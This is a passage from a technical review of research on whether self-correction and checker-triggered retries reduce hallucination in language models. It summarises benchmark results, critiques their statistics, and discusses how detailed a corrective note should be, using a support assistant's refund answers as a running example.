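Li concludes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. That is plausible, but 30 errors are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-Chat's correction rate, 6% to 35%, includes the other two models' rates. Li retried only wrong answers, so the results don't show how often retrying would spoil right ones. DeepSeek-Chat would have lost accuracy overall if retrying had spoiled six of its 470 right answers, whereas GPT-3.5 could have spoiled 44 of its 332 and still gained accuracy.

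In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark, CorrectBench, and ran several self-review methods on models including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The methods often helped on hard questions, but DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most tests. They suggest that such models already do much of their correcting before they give a first answer.

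Self-correction has worked better when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Boolean satisfiability problems, in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. Self-correction raised accuracy from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of all problems. On a separate set of hard reasoning tasks, self-correction helped more when answers were easier to verify.

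When answers are harder to check, the model's judgement seems to be the weak point. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models write their reasoning in separate steps, find the first wrong step and restart from there. They reported gains of 20–40% when the right answers were used to identify failures. When the models had to judge their own answers, existing self-correction methods could break more answers than they fixed, although the step-by-step method still produced a slight net gain.

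The most recent results are mostly positive. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four self-review methods on 170 competition problems in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and method. The best method, Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly critiques and rewrites its own answer, raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 50.3%. At 42% accuracy, revision helps even if the share of right answers it spoils is slightly larger than the share of wrong answers it fixes. These gains are therefore weak evidence about whether self-review would help a support assistant that is already right nine times out of ten.

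Some gains also come from more readable replies rather than better reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes how a grading program may fail to find the answer in a model's first reply, for instance because the reply hit a length limit. If the second reply is readable, the program records a correction even though the model may already have had the right answer. Zou and colleagues count empty and unreadable answers as wrong, so their gains may include some of these cases.

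CorrectBench has a suspicious result of this kind. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the models averaged 18.6% before revision and 40.7% after Self-Refine. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would average 25%. If Tie and colleagues kept that format, many of the first answers were probably unreadable or incomplete.

Another large gain also seems to have come partly from repairing a very poor first attempt. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on grade-school maths by 25.5 points, fixing 381 answers and spoiling 44. Those 44 were 19.1% of the answers that had been right, which implies a starting accuracy of only about 17%. Tie and colleagues measured 82% for the instruction-tuned version of that model on the same type of problem, so a better first prompt might have raised the score more than revision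 did.

Self-review also works less well when the question itself contains the error. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) altered true theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. Up to three attempts with self-correction substantially improved Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's results, but the best final score was only 34.8%. A customer creates a simpler version of the same problem by asking "How do I use my 30-day refund window?" when no such window exists.

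### Factual claims

A model can check a satisfiability answer against the given formula, but to check a remembered fact, it has to recall the fact again. Some methods try to make the second attempt more independent. Chain-of-Verification, for example, has the model answer separate questions about its draft so that the draft's wording has less influence. But as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the answers still come from the same model memory. If "30 days" is the most familiar refund window in that memory, a separate question is likely to produce it again.

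Fewer experiments isolate factual claims, and their results are weaker. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions mostly about facts, and in 10 of 28 on grade-school maths. The format may explain part of the difference, because with only two options any change to a right answer makes it wrong. In the HalluScope experiments, generic self-refinement sometimes raised the hallucination rate.

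In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of format by giving six models the same questions in free-answer and multiple-choice form. The models ranged from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each could revise its answers up to five times. The questions came from two sets. TinyTruthfulQA contains factual questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions, and the other set tests reasoning by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

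With free answers to the factual questions, the first rounds replaced many misconceptions with truths, but later rounds spoiled a growing number of correct answers. With multiple choice, the models rarely spoiled a right answer and rarely fixed a wrong one. Accuracy on both tasks was mostly flat after the first or second round. A support assistant writes free answers, so it would get the less stable pattern. (Another model graded the free answers on TinyTruthfulQA, so some of the apparent changes may be grading errors.)

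Accuracy can rise slightly even when a model guesses a great deal as it revises. Stav and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. For every 1,000 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 110 right at first. When it revised its answers, it changed 85 of those to wrong ones and corrected 110 others, for a final total of 135. It therefore lost more than three-quarters of its original right answers. At that rate, most customers who had received a correct answer from a support system would then receive a wrong one.

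Tie and colleagues measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HotpotQA. Chain-of-Verification corrected 52.1% of the model's wrong answers and made 6.7% of its right answers wrong. The model's usual accuracy on that test was 88.3%, and the formula predicts that Chain-of-Verification would raise it only to 88.5%, which is no real improvement for the extra work.

Across all the models in CorrectBench, the effect of self-review on HotpotQA varied with the method. Self-Refine raised scores by 4.7 points and Chain-of-Verification by 2.3, while Reflexion lowered them by 11.2. Tie and colleagues also tested a version of Reflexion that could use external tools, which raised scores by 7.2 points.

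## Does retrying after an outside check reduce hallucination?

An outside check has two advantages over having the model review all its own answers. The model revises only the answers the checker rejects, so it has fewer chances to spoil correct ones, and the corrective note can include a description of the error. Four studies of these check-and-retry loops mostly found fewer hallucinations or better answers afterwards. None shows how much the note contributed, because the loops also changed the evidence, the model or the number of attempts.

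### Separating evidence from feedback

Peng and colleagues tested LLM-Augmenter in 2023 with an early ChatGPT, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. But the team measured the gains from retrieved evidence and from feedback separately, which later studies often fail to do.

Their main measure was Knowledge F1, which compares the words of an answer with the words of the evidence. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the evidence, and $R$ is the share of the evidence's words that appear in the answer, then

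$$\text{Knowledge F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For a third test, on questions that require combining Wikipedia tables and passages, the researchers instead compared each answer's words with those of the correct answer. The table gives all scores as percentages. "Ideal evidence" means that they supplied the relevant passages directly, without a search.

| Test | ChatGPT alone | With evidence | With evidence and feedback |
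|---|---|---|---|
| News chat | 26.7 | 35.0 | 36.4 |
| News chat, ideal evidence | 26.7 | 57.4 | 60.8 |
| Customer service | 31.3 | 34.1 | 37.4 |
| Customer service, ideal evidence | 31.3 | 45.6 | 52.8 |
| Wikipedia questions | 0.6 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

Retrieved evidence accounts for most of the improvement in every row except customer service with ordinary search, where evidence added 2.7 points and feedback added 3.3. Peng and colleagues attribute gains of about 10 points on news chat and 6 on customer service to retrieved evidence, but those totals include the gains from feedback.

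The feedback gains on the two conversation tests are hard to interpret because the same word-overlap formula was used to check answers and to score them. Retrying whenever overlap is low tends to raise average overlap, whether or not the answers contain fewer false claims. Feedback also made the customer service answers 38% longer, and longer answers can repeat more of the evidence. On several measures, these answers became slightly less similar to replies written by people.

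The Wikipedia test is better evidence, since it scores replies against the correct answer. With feedback, ChatGPT's replies contained 34% of the words in the correct answer, up from 15%. The share of words in the replies that were also in the correct answer rose only from 7% to 9%, so the replies were still mostly other text.

Peng and colleagues also tried something close to plain resampling, asking ChatGPT twice and keeping the answer with the higher overlap score. This helped slightly, but much less than feedback did. This suggests that the feedback did more than provide a second chance, at least on a score it was designed to raise.

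People also rated the complete system's customer service answers as more useful than ChatGPT's. But this comparison changed both evidence and feedback, so it can't separate their effects, and the raters agreed little better than chance (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Flagging single answers and claims

A checker that identifies the wrong part of an answer gives the model more information for its retry. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) tests such a checker on questions answered from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. For "What is the capital of Australia?", the software retrieves a small part of the graph around Australia, and the model picks its answer from the names in it. Any name the model returns that is not on the benchmark's list of correct answers counts as a hallucination.

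The detector, KG-Guard, is a small neural network that examines how a proposed answer connects to the entities in the question. For example, if the model, Llama 4 Scout, picks Sydney and KG-Guard flags it, the next request contains the question, the graph, the model's last response and a message listing Sydney as flagged. The model gets up to five such refinements.

The table shows the results on two English benchmarks and a Polish one, PUGG. F1 gives partial credit when a question has several correct answers and the model finds only some of them. Exact match requires all of the correct answers and no others.

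| Benchmark | F1 before | F1 after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 59.5 | 72.5 | 42.8 | 60.4 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 57.2 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 68.8 |
| PUGG | 53.1 | 67.2 | 45.3 | 62.3 |

On average, F1 rose by 13.8 points and exact match by 17.4. Most of the gain came at the first refinement. After five refinements, a substantial share of questions still had a flagged answer. A retry-then-escalate policy would send those questions to a person.

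These gains are large, and the scores come from comparing the model's answers with known correct answers, not from the checker. But Sawczyn and colleagues do not explicitly state which questions they counted, and this affects what the gains mean. The model can choose only names in the retrieved graph. On ComplexWebQuestions, the graph contained a correct answer for 39.9% of all test questions. Leaving out the questions on which the model abstained raises that to about 57%. The exact-match score of 68.8% is higher than both figures, so it can't be the share of questions in either set for which the model chose a correct name.

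The gain has at least two possible explanations. The scores may cover only questions whose answer was in the graph, in which case the loop did help the model find correct answers. Or they may count an abstention as right when the graph had no answer, in which case much of the gain could come from the model replacing wrong names with abstentions. That would still reduce hallucination, but the customer would get no answer.

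The experiment also didn't test plain resampling. Each flag removes a name from a short list (the graphs for ComplexWebQuestions averaged about 16 entities), so even a model that guessed would have better odds on the next attempt. This advantage is legitimate, because the detector never sees the correct answers, but it wouldn't carry over to a support assistant, which can invent any deadline.

KG-Guard also needs training on labelled answers from the same question-answering system. Its F1 for detecting hallucinations on ComplexWebQuestions was 87.4, only 3.9 points above the 83.5 that a detector would score by flagging every name, because about 72% of the proposed names were wrong.

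*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) studies long, open-ended replies by Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. Its checker reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while writing. One probe (a small classifier trained on these numbers) finds the factual claims, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which looked up the claims on the web. The checker therefore learned from outside evidence but looks nothing up when it runs.

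When the detector flags a claim, the software prompts Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. In the main test, Gemma wrote 32 candidate responses to each flag. The software chose between retracting and correcting by majority vote, then used further probes to pick the best response of the winning kind. Prasad and colleagues had also trained Gemma with reinforcement learning that rewarded good retractions and corrections.

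The whole method reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original Gemma. Of every 100 original hallucinations:

- 10 disappeared because the trained model hallucinated less even without corrections.
- 35 disappeared because the software inserted each correction while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 disappeared, on balance, because the corrections and retractions dealt with the flagged claims themselves.

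Corrections made during writing accounted for the largest part of the reduction in hallucination, and a policy that waits for a finished answer can't make them. Without them, the reduction was 31%. Gemma without the extra training achieved about the same reduction when it used the same detector and corrections during writing, so a developer could get a sizeable gain without retraining the model. Corrections during writing also led Gemma to make about 7% fewer factual claims per answer, so part of the reduction may come from its saying less.

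The trained model's remaining hallucinations fell into four groups:

| Outcome | Per 100 hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The detector missed the claim | 44 |
| Gemma replaced the claim with a correct one | 12 |
| Gemma retracted the claim properly | 20 |
| The detector flagged the claim, but Gemma handled it badly | 24 |

Even when the check correctly flagged an error, Gemma supplied the right fact only 22% of the time. It had no new evidence, which may be why it retracted more claims than it corrected.

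Correction may also have caused harm by adding around five new errors. After the first two effects, 55 of the original 100 hallucinations remained. Catching and resolving them at the rates in the table would have removed about 18, but the net reduction was 13. One possible source of the new errors is false alarms, which made up about 15% of the detector's flags.

Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers. If it wrongly labels some kind of claim as false, the detector learns the same mistake, and Gemini's grading then counts that mistake as correct. Prasad and colleagues audited many of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

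### A loop at an X-ray laboratory

The study closest to a company's support assistant comes from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers staff questions from logbooks, technical documents, maintenance requests and chat messages. A technician might ask it how colleagues last fixed a particular fault.

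The assistant retrieves documents, and GPT-5.4 drafts an answer with citations. A faster model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then checks whether the draft answers the question, cites its sources well and is concise. A draft that fails gets one targeted rewrite.

A separate corrective loop scores the draft:

$$s = 0.4\rho + 0.3g + 0.3c - 0.05n$$

Here $\rho$ is the relevance of the retrieved evidence, $g$ is how well that evidence supports the draft, $c$ is the draft's completeness, and $n$ is the number of named entities that the system can't find in its knowledge graph. Sainju and colleagues set the weights by hand. The system rewords the search query, may change its search method, and drafts a new answer if $s$ is below 0.4, if more than half of the retrieved documents look irrelevant, or if at least three entities remain unverified. After two such rounds, it returns the best draft it has, without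 escalating to a person.

The formula gives groundedness so little weight that an unsupported answer can pass. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 1 and the assistant answers the refund question with "30 days". The refund page is relevant, so $\rho = 1$, and the answer looks complete, so $c = 1$. Nothing on the page supports the answer, so $g = 0$. The score is 0.7, well above the threshold, so the loop never starts. Claude's earlier check might still catch the missing support.

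Sainju and colleagues had a model write 50 test questions from the facility's documents, which could answer 49 of them. They compared two search systems, each with and without the loop. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't support.

| Search system | Loop | Hallucination rate | Essential facts included | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
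| Text search | No | 9.4% | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| Text search | Yes | 7.9% | 66.1% | 60.6% |
| Text and graph search | No | 11.3% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| Text and graph search | Yes | 8.7% | 70.3% | 64.1% |

Hallucination was lower with the loop in both comparisons, but neither difference is statistically significant. The share of correct answers fell in one comparison and rose in the other. Sainju and colleagues say they could not establish these differences, but they do not claim that the systems are equal. They averaged three runs, but the runs reused stored answers, so the averages do not show how much a fresh run would vary.

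A second test removed one component at a time from the full system, using 19 of the questions, selected to include more hard ones. This time the hallucination rate was slightly lower without the loop (7.1%) than with it (7.7%). Removing the check by Claude and its single rewrite raised the rate to 11.4%. That step resembles a corrective note more than the loop does, because it rewrites a draft to fix a stated fault without searching again. But 19 questions are too few to show that either the loop or the check and rewrite had an effect.

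Other changes made a much larger difference. The assistant normally uses a specialised model to rank the documents it finds. When the researchers replaced that model with an older method that often failed to produce a usable ranking, the hallucination rate rose from 7.7% to 30.0%. On the full set of questions, the rate ranged from 5.6% to 30.6% across ten answering models, with everything else unchanged. A developer with a high hallucination rate should probably look at the search results and the choice of model before adding retries.

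Sainju and colleagues also varied the maximum number of corrective rounds from zero to five on the same 19 questions. They raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 so that the loop would run on nearly every question, including those with a good first draft. They measured faithfulness, which is one minus the hallucination rate.

| Maximum rounds | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 0.89 |
| 1 | About 0.91 |
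| 4 or 5 | 0.81–0.84 |

The rise in scores after one round is within the error band, and scores were statistically flat up to three rounds. Allowing even one round changed nearly every answer, but the revisions did not make the answers measurably better grounded. Scores fell at four and five rounds, as the formula for fixing and spoiling would predict when a system keeps revising answers that are already good. With so few questions, the fall could also be chance.

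Sainju and colleagues say the sweep supports their limit of two rounds. The sweep gives no reason to allow more, but it doesn't show that two rounds are better than one or none. The loop also mixes new searches with new drafts, so even if there were a clear improvement, we couldn't tell whether the model had used feedback or received better documents.

### Why 50 questions are not enough

A hallucination rate of about 9% means that most claims are fine in either version, and a small study sees few of the claims that differ. A standard formula estimates how many are needed. If the true rates are $p_1$ without the loop and $p_2$ with it, the number of independent claims required in each version is

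$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a drop from 9.4% to 7.9%:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0852+0.0728)}{0.015^2} \approx 5{,}500$$

The difference is squared in the denominator, so small effects are very expensive to detect.

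| Drop in hallucination rate | Independent claims needed per version |
|---|---|
| 9.4% to 7.9% | 5,500 |
| 11.3% to 8.7% | 2,100 |
| 9.4% to 4.7% | 460 |

If each answer contained ten independent claims, 5,500 claims would take 550 questions. But claims in the same answer aren't independent. When the search returns the wrong document, several claims may fail together. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

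$$1+(m-1)k$$

where $m$ is the number of claims per answer and $k$ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. With ten claims and a modest correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so the study needs about 1,540 questions for each version.

Failures in the Advanced Photon Source data clustered in this way around particular questions. All five versions of the assistant that Sainju and colleagues tested hallucinated on the same two troubleshooting questions.

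That pattern also makes pairing useful. If both versions answer the same questions, a researcher can compare them question by question, so questions that both get wrong don't add noise to the difference. When the two versions vary by similar amounts, pairing multiplies the number of questions needed by roughly $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the versions' hallucination rates on the same question.

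| Design, with ten claims per answer | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each version, independent claims | 550 per version |
| Different questions for each version, correlated claims ($k=0.2$) | 1,540 per version |
| Same questions for both versions, $r=0.5$ | About 770 |
| Same questions for both versions, $r=0.8$ | About 310 |

The values of $k$ and $r$ here are illustrative, and published results suggest that the real requirement may be higher. Sainju and colleagues used paired comparisons, and their 95% interval for the difference between text search and a basic keyword search runs from a drop of 8.5 points to a rise of 4.3. If a test of the loop had the same spread, detecting a 1.5-point drop would take more than 1,800 questions. It could take fewer if the loop left most answers unchanged, because the two versions' results would then be more alike.

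### Isolating the corrective note

A fair test of the note needs at least four versions of the same system.

| Version | What happens after a rejection | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | The first draft stands | — |
| Plain resampling | The model gets the same request again | The value of another chance |
| Generic note | The model learns that its answer failed | The value of knowing that something is wrong |
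| Specific note | The model learns which claim failed and why | The value of the details |

Without a plain-resampling version for comparison, researchers can attribute to the note an improvement that any second attempt would have produced. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and hallucinates on 200 of them. The checker rejects 70% of the hallucinated answers and 5% of the good ones, or 140 and 40 answers respectively. The system asks those 180 questions again without a note, and the model hallucinates at the same 20% rate, giving 36 hallucinated answers. Adding the 60 that the checker missed brings the total to 96. The hallucination rate has fallen from 20% to 9.6% without the model receiving any feedback.

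Real retries would probably do worse than this, because a question that produced one hallucination is more likely to produce another. The resampling version would measure how much worse they do.

The same example shows why the checker should not be used to score the results. It rejected 180 of the 1,000 first answers, or 18%, but would reject only about 32 of the final answers, or 3.2%. Measured this way, the retry removed more than four-fifths of the failures, while the true hallucination rate only halved. The cardiology study's caution that a passing answer isn't necessarily correct also applies to evaluations scored by the checker.

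The judge should also be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the checker. At the Advanced Photon Source, Claude models judged answers written by GPT-5.4, which avoids the risk that a model favours its own writing. But the quick check that could trigger a rewrite also used a Claude model, so the two may have missed similar errors. A second judge, Gemini, largely agreed with Claude about which essential facts the answers contained. A safer test would use a model from a third family or a person who sees the evidence but doesn't know which version produced the answer.

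All four versions should start from the same first drafts, so that accepted drafts are identical across versions and the comparison depends only on the rejected ones. If 20% of retries are hallucinated with plain resampling and 15% with a specific note, detecting the difference would take about 900 rejected drafts, before any reduction from pairing. At the rejection rate in the example, that means about 5,000 questions.

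The judge should score the final draft even if the checker rejected it again. Otherwise, a version could look better only because it withheld more answers. The evaluation should separately count abstentions and right answers that a retry made wrong. It should also count the claims in each answer, since a model can lower its hallucination count by saying less.

For a fair comparison with plain resampling, the test should also give every version the same number of attempts and the same temperature, set high enough that answers vary.

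## What should the corrective note say?

A specific note takes more work to produce than a bare rejection, because the checker has to find the error and explain it. That extra work is wasted if the model would have done just as well by trying again. Experiments disagree on whether it would, partly because they tested different things: number puzzles, computer code, descriptions of pictures and, less often, facts.

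### Puzzles that needed no critique

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared plain resampling with corrective notes of increasing detail. GPT-4 was given 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched. In Blocksworld, it had to plan the moves that put a set of blocks into a required arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld was the same task with unrelated words in place of the familiar ones. A conventional program checked every answer, and the model had up to 15 tries per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

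| Problem | One try | Resampling | Note: "wrong" | Note: first error | Note: all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 28 | 36 | 38 | – |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 40 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 68 | 60 | 87 | 83 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Trying again helped everywhere, but the amount of detail in the note mattered in only one row of the table. With 25 tries, resampling solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems, 44% of the colouring problems and 14% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, more than any of the notes achieved in 15. The extra tries are practical because a resampling prompt stays the same length, while the prompts with notes also contained every earlier attempt and so grew with each round. This makes the effect of the notes hard to isolate, because a model that received a useful note also received its own wrong answers, and the two effects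 may have cancelled out.

Blocksworld is the exception. A note about the first faulty move raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above what resampling achieved. The same kind of note did nothing in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic. My guess is that GPT-4 could use a note about a block that has another block on top of it, but not one saying that the action "succumb" requires "pain". A refund policy in plain English is closer to the first case.

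There are other reasons to doubt that the puzzle results carry over to factual answers. The checking program never accepted a wrong solution, so an extra guess could only help. A checker that reads ordinary English makes mistakes, so each new guess is another chance for it to accept a hallucination. The puzzles also had many valid solutions, which made a lucky guess fairly likely, whereas the refund page supports no deadline at all. If the model guessed 30 days, then 60, then 14, a checker that works properly would reject all three, even though 14 is the true deadline. Only an abstention can pass, and a note can point the model towards one.

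### Notes that gave details

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how often models fixed errors planted in good answers. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers to hard questions, mostly about software and maths. Another model made one small change to each answer, such as swapping a name or number, reversing cause and effect, or deleting a crucial detail. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without a note. The table gives the percentage of errors they fixed.

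| What the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A request to improve the answer | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| A note that the answer was wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| A note on what was wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| A note on how to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample of 400 damaged answers. Every extra piece of information helped, and the weaker model gained far more from it. The last row overstates what a real policy can do, because whoever planted the error knows how to undo it, while the checker in the refund case knows only that the page contains no 30-day limit. The third row is a better guide to hallucination. In that row, the stronger model gained about 6 points over a plain request, and the weaker one gained about 17.

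Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used real conversations in which a user had complained about a model's answer. The larger model resolved 89% of these complaints when it saw the user's comment and 70% when it didn't. The smaller one resolved 53% with the comment and 26% without it. These figures deserve less weight than the ones in the table. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (0.24 out of a possible 1, against 0.81 on the planted errors). Part of the gain may also come from models complying with complaints that were mistaken.

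In the same experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked the judge which of two revisions was better overall. It preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revisions without feedback 38% of the time and those with feedback 27% of the time, with the rest tied. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed a planted error, the judge picked that revision just 55% of the time. It seems to have rewarded style, so a developer comparing corrective notes should check whether the particular false claim is gone rather than which answer reads better.

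A message that states the fix works especially well when the checker can identify the fix with certainty. Handschuh and colleagues had a model draft formal rules from sentences of policy. Some drafts contained a punctuation error, for which the checker's standard message was "expected ';'". Starting from the same faulty drafts, the model repaired the error at the first request in 5 of 10 runs with that message and in 10 of 10 with a message that spelled out the fix. In a wider set of drafts, the share repaired within two attempts rose from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. These samples are small. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least as large as each of these about 3% of the time, but runs that reuse the same drafts are not fully independent.

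The most direct comparison for hallucination comes from models that read images. In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a checker that marks hallucinated words, classifies the error and explains it. They then varied how much of its diagnosis they passed on over four rounds of revision. One test used questions with known answers. Another, AMBER, measured how many descriptions of 1,004 images contained a hallucination. All figures are percentages.

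| Note | Qwen3-VL-8B: correct answers | Qwen3-VL-8B: descriptions with a hallucination | LLaVA-1.5-7B: descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 68.8 | 54.2 | 33.3 |
| "May be incorrect" | 76.8 | 64.4 | 33.3 |
| Marks the faulty words | 77.6 | 53.1 | 30.4 |
| Also gives the type of error | 79.4 | 54.2 | 28.3 |
| Also explains the error and how to correct it | 81.2 | 52.9 | 20.5 |

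The generic note produced about two-thirds of the improvement in correct answers, so most of that gain didn't depend on detail. But when Qwen3-VL described images, the same note raised the hallucination figure by ten points. The revised descriptions also covered slightly more of the objects actually in the pictures. This is probably because a model asked to improve a description adds to it, and some of the additions are false. A support assistant that responds to "check your answer" by writing a longer answer would have the same problem.

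Detail prevented that harm, but even the full diagnosis lowered Qwen3-VL's hallucination figure by only 1.3 points from where it started. LLaVA, an older and weaker model, improved a great deal. The differences between levels of detail are also small. Marking the faulty words and giving the type of error differ by about 13 questions on a test of 733, though the order was the same for both models. Images also differ from text as evidence. A model that has miscounted the trucks in a photograph can look again and count correctly, but rereading the refund page cannot supply a deadline that the page doesn't give.

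### When the model ignores the note

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models better notes than any real checker could write. When a solver model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. Software hid the final answer if the feedback revealed it. The solver then tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, for up to ten rounds. The nine tasks ranged from competition maths and graduate science to general knowledge, and the solvers were three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

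Detailed feedback worked much better than a bare "The answer is wrong!" On the 30 problems of AIME, a maths competition, Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 with detailed feedback and 14 with only the bare message. On the science questions in GPQA, it scored 96.5% and 85.9% respectively. The 85.9% is surprisingly low, because with the usual four options, a model that never repeated a rejected one would be right by the fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern on other multiple-choice tests, where models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told they were wrong.

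All the solvers levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by acting on all the feedback. Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify why Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got questions wrong after ten rounds. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, it attributed 72% of the failures mainly to Claude not taking in clear and accurate feedback. It attributed another 25% to poor feedback, even though the feedback's writer knew the right answer. Across four of the tasks and both versions of Claude, failure to take in good feedback accounted for 63% to 100% of the remaining errors.

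The team mostly ruled out explanations for the resistance. It didn't track the model's confidence in its first answer, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, which suggests passing a question to a second model when the first is stuck, though the team did not test this. Gradually raising the temperature did little. Generating 25 new answers and discarding any that the solver had already tried worked better, but the models still fell short.

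A retry policy should therefore enforce the note in code where possible. Software can compare the new answer with the rejected one and treat a repeated "30 days" as a failure, without relying on the model to follow the note. The repetition test in the pseudocode already works this way.

### When the note repeats the error

A model that writes a note usually reads the evidence and the faulty answer together, and the answer can bias how it interprets the evidence. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a wakeboarder holding a tow rope, with no boat in view. The model described the rope as attached to a boat, presumably because tow ropes usually are. A note-writer that reads this description before looking at the photograph may also accept that there is a boat.

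Their method, TIGER, keeps the two apart:

1. Before any answer exists, the model lists the facts in the source as triples, such as (rope, held by, person).
2. The model writes its answer. In a separate request that doesn't include the source, it lists the answer's claims in the same form.
3. A fixed formula gives each claim a risk score.
4. The model receives the source, the answer and the riskiest claims, and rewrites only those parts.

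The risk of a claim $f$ is

$$r(f) = (1-s(f)) + \lambda c(f)$$

where $s(f)$ is its support, based on how closely it or a related claim matches a fact from the source, and $c(f)$ is its conflict, the strongest contradiction with any source fact. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much contradiction counts compared with lack of support.

Zhao and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a loop that captions images. The measured share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 7% without any repair and 8% with ordinary feedback, written by a model that saw the image and the caption together. Adding separate extraction brought it back to 7%, and adding the risk ranking lowered it to 5%. Despite the paper's title, the rise from 7% to 8% is too close to the variation between runs to establish that ordinary feedback adds hallucinations. The evidence that it made the captions worse in general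 is firmer, since they became clearly less similar to captions written by people.

A second test used 1,000 images, each missing an object you would expect in that setting. Ordinary feedback mentioned the missing object for 5% of the images, and TIGER's feedback mentioned it for 2%. This fits the theory, but the measure is rough because a note reading "there is no boat" also mentions a boat.

A text checker can easily reuse the first step by listing what the page says about deadlines before it sees the draft. The scoring is harder to reuse. From the refund page, TIGER might extract (approved refund, paid within, ten working days). From the assistant's second answer, it might extract (refund request, made within, ten working days). TIGER averages similarity across the three parts of a triple. Here the last parts are identical and the middle parts are close, so the false claim would score as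 fairly well supported. The conflict score wouldn't help, because it detects different conclusions about the same topic, and this error attaches the same conclusion to a different topic.

TIGER also selects a fixed share of the claims, rounded up, so it sends at least one back even if the source supports them all. A retry policy would need a threshold instead.

### Keep the rejected answer or start afresh?

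The loop described earlier resends the rejected answer, which the model may then copy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this risk on maths, science, code and puzzles. They gave models a problem either alone or with a wrong solution, which the models had to verify before writing their own. The figures below are averages over four sets of competition maths problems.

| Model | Correct with no draft | Correct with one wrong draft |
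|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
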